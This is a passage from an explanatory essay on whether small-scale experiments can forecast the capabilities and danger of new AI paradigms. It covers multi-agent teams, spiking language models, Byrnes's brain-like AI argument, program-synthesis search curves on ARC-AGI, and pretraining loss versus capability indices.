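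The same team also tested a way to get many base models with less compute. They pretrained a single 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, saved 14 checkpoints, and finished each with a short extra stage of 5 billion tokens. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the later checkpoints scored higher and improved faster, as in chess. A laboratory could use such checkpoints to measure how a new method responds to more pretraining without doing 14 separate runs, but not to measure how it responds to a larger model. Outsiders can use the checkpoints only if the developer publishes them.

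### Agents and teams of agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. Developers can build a new kind of agent, or a team of them, without training anything, so they can immediately try a new design on the strongest available model. Small runs therefore matter mainly for predicting how the design will work with future models.

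*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of team: agents working independently, agents directed by a coordinator, agents exchanging messages as equals, and agents with both a coordinator and direct messages. The study covered 260 configurations of nine models on six benchmarks, with the same total token budget for teams and single agents. The average effect of using a team was close to zero, but results varied widely. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where the work divides easily into parts. Independent teams did 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task where each step depends on the last.

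The researchers fitted a formula that predicts performance from the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. In cross-validation, it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. A simpler version with 4 parameters explained 36%, almost as much as the full version with 20. The formula was much better at choosing between designs. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on capability alone.

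The most important result for forecasting is that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this holds generally, experiments with weak models could favor a team design that would make stronger models perform worse. But the 45% threshold is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues calculated it from two coefficients, one of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the same study, however, teams of equals did slightly better than single agents on a set of office tasks, even though single agents already solved about 63% of them.

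The formula's main variable is a score on other benchmarks instead of a resource such as compute, so it is also not a scaling law in the usual sense. A forecaster would first have to predict that score for future models. The configurations had at most four agents, so they provide little evidence about larger teams.

Rare successes are also a problem on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds independently, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 0.5% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of the time. Tests of whole tasks on small models would record almost no successes until the models were already quite reliable at each step. Measuring success on individual steps could give an earlier signal, but only if the forecaster knows how errors combine. Real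 agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments, how errors spread depended heavily on how the team of agents was organized.

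## Brain-like AI

Reasoning training is hard to study on small models because they rarely succeed at anything worth rewarding. Brain-like AI might bring the opposite problem, since even a small training run could be dangerous. Some researchers borrow one feature of the brain, such as neurons that communicate in pulses, and otherwise train their networks in the usual way. Scaling laws already exist for these networks. Other researchers want to find the learning algorithm that the brain uses and build a system that keeps learning from its own experience. This is the kind of brain-like AI that worries people, and nobody has yet built a powerful example of it.

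### Spiking language models

In an ordinary neural network, a neuron can output any number. A spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1. In the usual model, as Pan, Feng and colleagues explain in *SpikingBrain* (2025), the neuron keeps a running total v of its input and fires when the total reaches a threshold V:

s_t = 1 if v_t ≥ V, and otherwise 0

v_(t+1) = λv_t - Vs_t + x_(t+1)

Here x is the new input and s is the output. The constant λ is below 1, so old input gradually leaks away, and firing subtracts V from the total. These networks could save a lot of energy on specialized chips, because a neuron that outputs 0 requires almost no computation.

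Gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in a neuron's input would change its output. If the output can only be 0 or 1, a small change in input almost never affects it, so engineers substitute a smooth curve for the jump between the two values when they calculate the adjustments. The rest of the training is the same as for any other language model, so loss can still serve as the performance metric.

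In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained 19 spiking language models with 58 million to 1 billion parameters, at four compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses of the different model sizes and took its lowest point as the best size. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.556, close to the 0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for transformers. The exponent is uncertain. It rises to 0.748 if embedding parameters are left out of the count, the same counting problem that Pearce and Song found in the first scaling laws. Fitting only two of the budgets gave 0.454, and fitting three gave 0.537.

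The team reports loss in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. A loss of L nats means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is e^(-L). At 2.76 nats, this is 6.3%, or about one in sixteen.

The largest model had 2.4 billion parameters and used 10²⁰ FLOP, ten times more than any run in the fit. Its loss was about 2.76 nats, close to the forecast of 2.74. The best loss at 10¹⁹ FLOP was about 3.06, so the predicted improvement was 0.32 and the actual improvement was 0.30. This is a good result for carrying the forecasting method over, although it is a single run and only a tenfold extrapolation in compute.

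To find out how much the spikes reduce performance, Saunders and colleagues repeated the experiment on a transformer and on RWKV without spikes. Their spiking model is based on RWKV, which, like an LSTM, carries forward a summary of earlier input.

| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer | RWKV without spikes | RWKV with spikes | Cost of spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.338 |
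| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.225 |

All losses are in nats. Compared with the same design without spikes, the spiking model gave the correct token a probability about 29% lower at the smallest compute budget and 20% lower at the largest. If the gap in loss kept shrinking by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, it would disappear near 10²² FLOP. If it kept shrinking by the same fraction instead, about 0.10 nats would remain at that budget.

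The steady fall in the extra loss from spiking may not be real. In a separate list of best losses, the team gives lower figures for the spiking model at the two middle budgets, 3.441 and 3.256, and its individual runs agree with these. With these figures, the extra loss would be 0.264 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 0.226 at 3 × 10¹⁸, and would hardly change at larger budgets. The run at 10²⁰ FLOP can't be used to check whether the fall is real, because the team trained no model without spikes at that scale.

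The floor of the curve is also uncertain. A fit to all 19 runs put it at about 2.7 nats, but the transformer had already reached 2.671 on the same text. The team says 19 points are too few to determine the formula's five constants. The study is also small, with compute budgets far below those of the Chinchilla experiments and only one run of each non-spiking model. It supports a forecast one order of magnitude ahead, but it can't show whether spiking models will eventually catch up.

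Much larger spiking models exist, but nobody scaled them up from small ones. Pan and colleagues made versions of SpikingBrain with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters by converting Qwen2.5-7B, an existing transformer. They replaced its attention layers with ones that need less compute, turned the neurons' outputs into counts of spikes, and trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens. The conversion took less than 2% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and the models performed about as well as open transformers. Most of that ability came from Qwen2.5-7B, so SpikingBrain is weak evidence of how spiking networks scale.

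Spiking language models have a regular scaling law, which is unsurprising because, for forecasting purposes, they are ordinary neural networks with an unusual component.

### Measuring a system that never stops learning

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, whereas people keep learning. The brain seems to divide learning between two systems. As *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer, explains, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, so they don't overwrite old memories. The neocortex changes slowly and works more like an artificial neural network, but language models have nothing that does the job of the hippocampus.

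Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, defines continual learning more strictly in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He reserves the term for systems that permanently change their own weights, build new knowledge on what they learned earlier, and work out things nobody has shown them. Looking facts up in a database does not count. His examples are the human brain, AlphaZero, and the deep Q-network, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games.

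The last two are encouraging for forecasters because researchers have already fitted scaling laws to similar systems. AlphaZero has no fixed training set, yet its rating in Jones's Hex experiments rose steadily with compute. The value-based methods that Rybkin and colleagues studied belong to the same family as the deep Q-network. But in these studies each agent practiced a single task whose rules never changed, and the researchers could then rate it on that task. A brain-like system would learn many things, in an order it partly chose itself.

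Testing such a system is awkward because it also learns from the test. Researchers could copy it, freeze the copy's weights and test that. But a frozen copy shows only what the system knows at that moment, and Byrnes has pointed out that it might fail a test and work out the answer later. A better measure would let the copy study an unfamiliar subject for a fixed time before the test. Here is an invented example with two learners:

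| Learner | Score at once | After 10 hours | After 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 70% |

A would score higher on a frozen test, and the two would score the same on a test after ten hours. B would prove far more capable only on the longest test, which takes ten times as much computation per measurement. Researchers would also have to retest old skills, in case learning new ones had made the system forget them.

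Prediction error works very well for language models but could be seriously misleading here, because an agent that chooses its own experience can lower its average error by avoiding anything unfamiliar. Compute is also an incomplete scale variable, since two copies of such an agent might use equal compute to learn quite different subjects. He and colleagues' tool-using agents already had this problem, even though the researchers had chosen the data. When agents choose for themselves, a forecaster would probably need many copies at each scale just to estimate the average.

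It is also unclear what would count as a small run. It could be a full-sized learner with a short life or a small learner with a full-length life. Using a short life resembles the forecasts of Khatri and colleagues, who extrapolated from the early part of a single run, but it would miss any ability that takes a long time to build up. Using a small learner is closer to how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss, but it assumes that a small learner can get through the same early stages as a large one.

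Byrnes writes that the only practical way to know what happens after millions of steps of a continual learning algorithm is to run them. He was explaining why a language model could not imitate a continual learner, and the claim would be too strong if applied to forecasting. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss without knowing what GPT-4 would write. A forecaster could perhaps predict a continual learner's average score in the same way, but predicting which subjects it will have mastered would be much harder.

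### Why small runs might already be dangerous

In June 2025 Byrnes made an argument that would rule out method transfer even if someone solved all these measurement problems. He describes the human cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that begins with random connections. A genome of about 25,000 genes has to hold the design of the whole brain and the rest of the body. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists and that AI researchers have not found it yet. He does not think language models have it or ever will.

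Byrnes then argues that the new algorithm would need very little compute. Based on his views about what the brain computes, he guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train a system to human level from scratch. He also puts the requirement at a thousandth of what developers used for the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The two estimates don't quite match, because a gaming GPU doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than six years. But he expects researchers to use something like ten data-center processors, which would finish in about three weeks at 10¹⁵ operations a second each.

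Byrnes defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He guesses that getting there from the first impressive system would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points. Language models get much of their ability by copying human text, so they become useful long before they can do everything people can. Byrnes thinks a brain-like learner, which could not copy in this way, would have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence by the time it could use language and do intellectual work beyond what language models can do. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a great deal of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it.

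If Byrnes is right about compute, experiments of the size described so far would be close to dangerous scale or past it. Marin tested its forecast on a run of 10²³ FLOP, five times his figure. Saunders and colleagues, a team of three with a donated computing grant, came within a factor of 200 of it. Researchers could stop at 10¹⁹ FLOP, fit a curve and extrapolate, but they would have little reason to stop there, since nobody regards a run of 10²² FLOP as dangerous. The larger run needed to test the extrapolation could also be dangerous itself.

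The AlphaZero comparison also supports the other side. Jones's curves show no sudden jump, and his results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. A brain-like learner that improved as regularly as AlphaZero would have a measurable curve long before it did anything impressive. Byrnes himself expects the new paradigm to pass through a stage of toy demonstrations, which would provide the small runs a forecaster needs. On his account, the data for a forecast might well be available, but hardly anyone would see a reason to collect it.

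### Replies to the argument

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety disagree with him and expect language models to lead fairly continuously to superintelligence. One common reply to his view is that weaker versions of a new algorithm should appear first. Somebody would find half the idea, or a form of it that needs a thousand times more compute, and others would improve it step by step. Greater speed, larger networks and cooperation between many copies could also make up for a flawed algorithm early on, so these advantages would not all arrive at once after the system reached human level.

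Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if some obstacle let a system do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. This is a weak point in the argument, because engineers often run into obstacles they had not thought of, and the brain may depend on many details instead of one central idea. Byrnes expects that the roughly 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works would quickly supply any missing details, but nobody can check that before someone finds the main algorithm.

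The history of language models suggests slower progress. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how quickly better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. In all three, the compute halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes five to seven years. In July 2026 Byrnes added that this gradual progress, to the extent that it is real, comes from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like algorithm would not share. He may be right, but his argument relies on his low estimate of the compute such an algorithm needs, which is disputed.

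Critics also say that powerful technologies rarely arrive fully developed. Byrnes concedes that it is rare for a very profitable technology to come from a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. His counterexamples are the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The bat and the suitcase show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but neither changed the world much. The chain reaction did, but Byrnes acknowledges that it depended on advances in nuclear physics. These cases show only that a sudden breakthrough is possible.

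Another objection is that the cortex and artificial networks may already work in much the same way. Several redesigned architectures, including RWKV and the xLSTM, perform roughly as well as transformers but not much better. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, RWKV without spikes stayed between 0.15 and 0.17 nats behind the transformer at every budget. Perhaps all these designs, and the cortex too, are versions of one general method whose results depend mainly on scale. But the artificial networks all learn by gradient descent on the same prediction task, so their similar performance could equally reflect a limitation that the brain does not have. If the important difference lies outside the cortex, for instance in the older regions that supply drives and rewards, brain-like AI might be a language model with additions, and existing scaling curves would still be of some use.

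Others doubt the hardware estimate. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing each one as a single byte would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 3,000 high-end gaming GPUs. This is only a rough comparison, because a connection in the brain may not correspond to a parameter. A rough estimate of the brain's computation over a human lifetime is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 15 times the figure derived from Byrnes's estimate. In 2025 that much computing cost around $200,000, which a small company or a university laboratory could easily afford. So his conclusion about small runs could hold even if his compute estimate is considerably too low. The conclusion depends more on whether the algorithm exists in such a simple form, and the evidence for that is indirect.

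In an interview early in 2026, Byrnes said he expects the new paradigm to combine fairly ordinary reinforcement learning with a better way of learning about the world. He declined to go into detail because he doesn't think the world is ready for such systems. Without those details, forecasters have nothing specific to test.

### Whether language models will stall

Byrnes argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. In 2025 he expected them to remain helpful research tools, like programming software and search engines. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, to show that an important insight can go undiscovered for a long time despite a large reward for finding it.

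The 2026 results in mathematics are strong evidence against the comparison with search engines. In August the mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed ten major problems that OpenAI had just announced it had solved, including a question in Ramsey theory that he had not necessarily expected to see settled in his lifetime. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, still doubted that language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results. By November the pace was closer to that. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, results separating major classes of algebraic problems, and a series of solved conjectures in combinatorics, all within ten days.

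Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

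Byrnes's more recent claim is narrower, and these results don't settle it. Early in 2026 he said that "plateau" had been the wrong word for what he expects, since chess programs have also kept improving at chess. He thinks language models cannot keep inventing new concepts and building on them over long periods, because whatever they work out after training stays in the context window (the text the model can currently read) and never enters the weights. He also gives less credit for mathematics that relies on Lean, because people developed the subject without a program to tell them which proofs were right. The Riemann proof came with no paper explaining its ideas, so it is hard to judge how many new concepts it contains. A person also chose the direction of the search.

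In the discussion of his March essay, critics replied that a model can write notes that make a new idea easier to use later, and that reinforcement learning on longer tasks should teach it to write better ones. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, which the model has to read without having learned the subject. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on memory in language models, is more optimistic and predicts that notes and longer context will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Another commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. This method turns a document directly into a small update to a model's weights. Byrnes does not count it as real continual learning either. If methods like these are enough, continual learning will be an addition to language models, and forecasters could measure its benefit across base models of different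 sizes, as they do with reasoning training.

The warning problem could arise even if language models keep improving, because they may discover the brain-like algorithm themselves. Byrnes says this would hardly change his concerns about what happens afterwards. It could leave even less time, since many AIs working as researchers might do 30 person-years of work in a few days or weeks. But they could also run scaling studies much faster than people can, if someone asked them to.

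Byrnes has proposed a thought experiment that could become a real test of his premise. A laboratory would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text. After training the model, it would put linear algebra textbooks into the context window and ask questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, and in March 2026 he wrote that nobody had tried the experiment. Filtering the text would be laborious, since linear algebra appears throughout science and engineering. But if a laboratory managed it, it could repeat the experiment at several model sizes and plot the scores against compute. Flat scores would support Byrnes, while rising scores would suggest that the limit he describes weakens as models grow.

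## Program synthesis and neurosymbolic AI

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets some requirement, usually a few examples of inputs and correct outputs. Unlike the brain-like learner that Byrnes describes, which nobody has built, it has existed for decades, and many people use it without knowing. Microsoft Excel's FlashFill feature takes the first few rows a user has typed, finds a short text-editing program that would produce them, and fills in the rest of the column. The search takes place in a domain-specific language, a small programming language with a fixed set of building blocks for one kind of task.

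Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or search. In a typical design, a network proposes likely programs, and an ordinary computer runs them and checks the results. Such a system can improve through more training, more search or a better language for writing the programs. Performance often follows a regular curve as training or search increases.

### Why brute-force search gives a straight line

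Suppose a language offers ten choices at each step. There are 10 programs with one step, 100 with two and 10^d with d steps, so a search that starts with the shortest programs needs about 10^d trials to find one of length d. Now take a test whose tasks need programs of 1 to 10 steps, with equally many tasks at each length. After T trials the search has covered every length up to log₁₀ T, so the share of tasks solved is

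S = log₁₀(T) / 10

Each tenfold increase in compute solves another 10% of the tasks. The share of tasks solved forms a straight line when plotted against the number of trials on a logarithmic axis, so someone who had run only the first 1,000 trials could forecast the rest.

The line is straight only because this invented test spreads its tasks evenly. If most tasks needed between 4 and 7 steps, the curve would rise slowly at first, climb steeply between 10⁴ and 10⁷ trials, and then level off. A straight line partly reflects which tasks the test's designers chose.

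If a new building block halves the length of every program, a task that needed 8 steps and 10⁸ trials then needs 4 steps and 10⁴ trials.

| Trials | Solved in the old language | Solved in the new language |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 10² | 20% | 40% |
| 10³ | 30% | 60% |
| 10⁴ | 40% | 80% |
| 10⁵ | 50% | 100% |
| 10⁸ | 80% | 100% |

The table does not count the new block as an eleventh choice at every step. With that choice included, a 4-step program takes about 11⁴, or 14,641, trials. A block that shortened nothing would raise the number of trials for an 8-step program from 100 million to 214 million, so adding blocks at random is a poor strategy.

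A good block shortens the search more on harder tasks. Halving the length of a 2-step program cuts the search by a factor of 10, while halving a 10-step program cuts it by a factor of 100,000. Once the block exists, method transfer works well, because a new search of 1,000 trials is enough to show that the slope has doubled. But the old curve can't be used to predict when somebody will find such a block or how much it will help.

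Early attempts at the ARC-AGI puzzles ran into these difficulties. François Chollet designed the puzzles to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) explains that search programs usually had to build a complete solution before they could tell whether any part of it was useful, and many therefore looked no further than 3 or 4 steps. Most solved less than 10% of the puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest reached 20.6%, apparently because it had better building blocks, assembling its answers from a large collection of pieces computed from the input grid.

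### Straight lines and exponential costs

A straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis looks like steady progress, but the number of trials needed may be rising exponentially. On the invented test, going from 10% to 20% takes 90 extra trials, and going from 80% to 90% takes 900 million. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calls such charts "log-x charts" and describes exponentially rising cost as the signature of brute force.

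Ord compared OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, with a study that ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. The study's results also looked straight between about 20% and 80% solved, so the shape of o1's line could not be used to tell whether the model did any better than repeated guessing, though Ord thought it probably did. He would count a higher plateau or a steeper slope as substantial progress, but was less impressed by reducing the compute needed for every score by the same factor. One of his examples of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. This halves the exponent in the compute needed to look ahead and so doubles the slope, as halving the program lengths did above.

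Ord also underestimated how quickly the cost of solving ARC-AGI puzzles would fall. OpenAI's o3 had scored 88% on the benchmark at about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for a person. Ord forecast that closing this gap would take about five years at the historical rate, with costs falling about fourfold a year. A year after o3, GPT-5.2 achieved a similar score for about $12 per puzzle, 390 times less than a later estimate of $4,500 for o3. That drop would have taken more than four years at the historical rate, although most of it came from running fewer attempts in parallel.

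### Sampling programs from a language model

*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) provides the best-documented search curve for ARC-AGI. For each puzzle, Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs and ran them on the example grids. He then showed the model what its 12 most promising failures had produced and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. The final answers came from a vote among the programs that got all the examples right. This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

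Without the correction step, each doubling of the number of programs solved about an additional 3% of the puzzles. That is about 10% for each tenfold increase, which happens to match the slope in the invented example. The same derivation explains the line. If the model has a probability p of writing a correct program, it needs about 1/p attempts, so log₁₀(1/p) takes the place of program length. A puzzle that the model gets right once in 10,000 attempts is like a task that needs 4 steps. The network makes correct programs more likely. Greenblatt points out that choosing among 6,000 random Python programs would not work at all.

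Greenblatt's changes to the method saved a great deal of sampling:

| Method | Programs per puzzle to solve 37% | Programs per puzzle to solve 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 43,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Best prompt | 4,096 | 100,000 |
| Several prompts, with corrections | Not estimated | About 8,000 |

Only the last figure was measured, and the others are extrapolated from fitted lines. Together the changes had the same effect as drawing about 180 times as many samples, and the whole project took six days. The better prompt also made the line slightly steeper. Between 37% and 50%, the figures imply a gain of about 2.5 percentage points per doubling of samples with the first prompt and about 2.8 with the best one. A forecast from the first curve alone would have greatly overestimated the compute needed to reach 50%, even though the model's weights never changed.

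ARC Prize, the foundation that runs contests on the puzzles, tested an early version of o1 in September 2024. The model solved 21.2% of the public puzzles, about as many as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but took roughly ten times as long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) says that OpenAI's curve for o1 on mathematics problems and Greenblatt's curve show the same log-linear relationship, and that any brute-force search produces a similar one. The foundation estimated that beating the benchmark by brute force would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. Greenblatt's line gives a similar estimate, with about 80% of puzzles solved at 100 million programs. But 100 million is nearly 16 doublings beyond the largest sample he reports for his best prompt, and he expected the fit to fail in fewer than ten.

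These laws describe how search scales, because the network stayed fixed and only the number of attempts changed. A developer can use them to decide how much more sampling is worthwhile, but they do not predict what a better model or prompt would achieve.

Chollet counts a language model that writes and runs code as neurosymbolic. In the discussion of Greenblatt's results, critics replied that almost any capable system would then qualify. By Chollet's definition, today's coding agents are already neurosymbolic, and the scaling laws of language models describe an important part of these agents. A system that relied mainly on search would need its own scaling curves.

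### A scaling law for the network

Symbolic regression means finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. If x is 1, 2 and 3 and y is 2, 5 and 10, the formula could be x² + 1. In *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression*, Otte, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 6.5 to 93 million parameters to read 64 data points and write the formula directly. As training compute increased roughly a thousandfold, the share of formulas recovered exactly rose from about 3% to 60%. Both this share and the loss followed power laws. The fitted law predicts 80% at 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the team did not test this.

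This scaling law describes only the neural part of the system, because the amount of search was fixed. Each model wrote 128 formulas for every table, and the team kept the one that fitted best. The result is good evidence that the method transfers, since the usual procedure gave regular curves on a very different kind of problem. Some details had to be measured again, such as the best learning rate, which rose with model size but usually falls in language models.

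However, the test was fairly easy. Its formulas came from the same set of 100,000 as the training formulas, with new constants and new data, so the models had been trained on every type of formula in the test. The formulas had at most two variables and used only eight operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, negation, square roots, exponentials and sines. Because logarithms were not included, models of any size could only approximate data generated by a logarithm unless researchers added the operation and retrained them.

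### Making the search itself faster

In *Presynthesis*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a scaling law for search without a neural network. Their main system writes database queries from examples and saves time by proving that whole groups of programs cannot be right. In one illustration, a tiny language contains 16 programs, each of which changes a four-digit binary number in two steps. Each step either shifts the digits left by one or two places or adds 1 or 2. The correct output is 0110. Checking only the last digit rules out 4 programs, and checking the last two rules out 14.

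Finer checks leave fewer programs to try but take longer to compute. When the system did all the computation during the search, the total time first fell and then rose as the checks became finer. The team then did most of the computation once, in advance, for a wide range of possible inputs. With this change, the search kept getting faster as the checks became finer, and with the finest checks it was 6.3 times as fast as with none. Dong and colleagues suggest, by analogy with the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, that finer checks should in principle always speed up the search, given enough computing resources.

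The evidence for this is preliminary. The team tried only four levels of checking and fitted no formula. The levels are also unevenly spaced. Going from the second to the third roughly doubled the number of connections in the precomputed structure, while going from the third to the fourth multiplied it by 80, so it is hard to place a fifth level on the axis. Preparation time grew from about one second at the first level to 12 hours at the fourth. In a second experiment, on text editing, the last refinement shortened the average search by 12% but took 55 times as much preparation.

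Given ten minutes per task, the system failed on 1,213 of 3,817 database tasks. In 653 of these cases, the main reason was that its language lacked a feature the query needed. Faster search cannot fix those failures, so even with unlimited compute, the system could solve only about 83% of the tasks using this language.

### Systems that learn their own building blocks

People have to extend such a language by hand unless the system can extend it itself. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained one network to turn examples into a program made of learned tokens and another to run the program one token at a time. In one experiment, the training tasks shifted a sequence to the left by 1 to 5 places. Given only inputs and outputs, the system learned one token for a one-place shift and another for a two-place shift.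 It could then write a program for an eight-place shift using six tokens.

Finding such programs still required a search. On shifts of 6 to 10 places, the network's first proposed program was never right. Sampling more programs raised accuracy to 10%, and gradient search, which applies gradient descent to the program itself, raised it to 99%. A forecaster who tested only the first proposals would have measured 0% accuracy and had nothing to extrapolate.

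Gradient search raised accuracy from 17% to 91% on another test, which required the system to combine operations it had learned separately. Accuracy rose consistently with the number of search steps and starting points, although Macfarlane and colleagues did not fit a scaling law to the results. This trend describes how well the system recombines tokens it already has. To forecast new abstractions, researchers would need to know the model size or amount of training at which a token such as the two-place shift first appears.

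Recent ARC-AGI results show how much a change of representation can matter. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an agent in simple games without telling it the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games. The same model scored 95.35% with Schema, a system that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema also replays low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and keeps the better score, but that is unlikely to explain most of such a large gain. No curve of score against training compute could have predicted the gain, because the model's weights were the same with and without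 Schema.

Newer models do some of this without being told to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that Astra described the games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking them. Under the standard test conditions, it scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest. The better score cost less because the model finished the games in fewer actions. This reverses the pattern on Ord's charts and makes the cost of a run a poor scale variable for such an agent.

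*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry its reasoning over from one move to the next, and 70.3% under standard conditions. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original puzzles, the winning contest score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Better models, more training and better methods all contributed to these gains, so we can't tell from the scores how much came from new abstractions. Costs at the low end have also fallen. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU, that nearly matches Greenblatt's score on the original puzzles.

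A forecaster could try to measure how the language grows. DreamCoder, an earlier research system, alternates between solving tasks and adding useful pieces of its solutions to a library. Researchers could run a system like this at several scales, freeze each library, and measure how many trials it takes to solve a fixed set of new tasks. The curve might be smooth enough to extrapolate if many additions to the library each helped a little, but it would jump if a few accounted for most of the improvement, and small runs would be little help in predicting the next jump. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, and these could provide a suitable test.

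## From a predicted score to a predicted danger

The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is that the measured quantity tracks danger. Forecasters predict a loss, an Elo rating or a share of puzzles solved, but people worry about whether a system can find software vulnerabilities or do research unaided. To infer these abilities from a predicted score, a forecaster needs systems that people have already built and tested. That inference can fail for a new paradigm even if its scaling curve is smooth, because the new systems may reach a familiar score with different abilities.

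### Equal loss, different abilities

Reasoning training has already made one predicted score, pretraining loss, an unreliable guide to a model's danger. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on held-out code of its own. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards, arguing that most training techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large dataset. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

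A Japanese summary of the reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these figures, with an index that combines many capabilities into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. On a similar index from Epoch AI, the best models without reasoning training improve by about 6 points a year. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three years. Ranking the four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although it scored well below o1 and o3.

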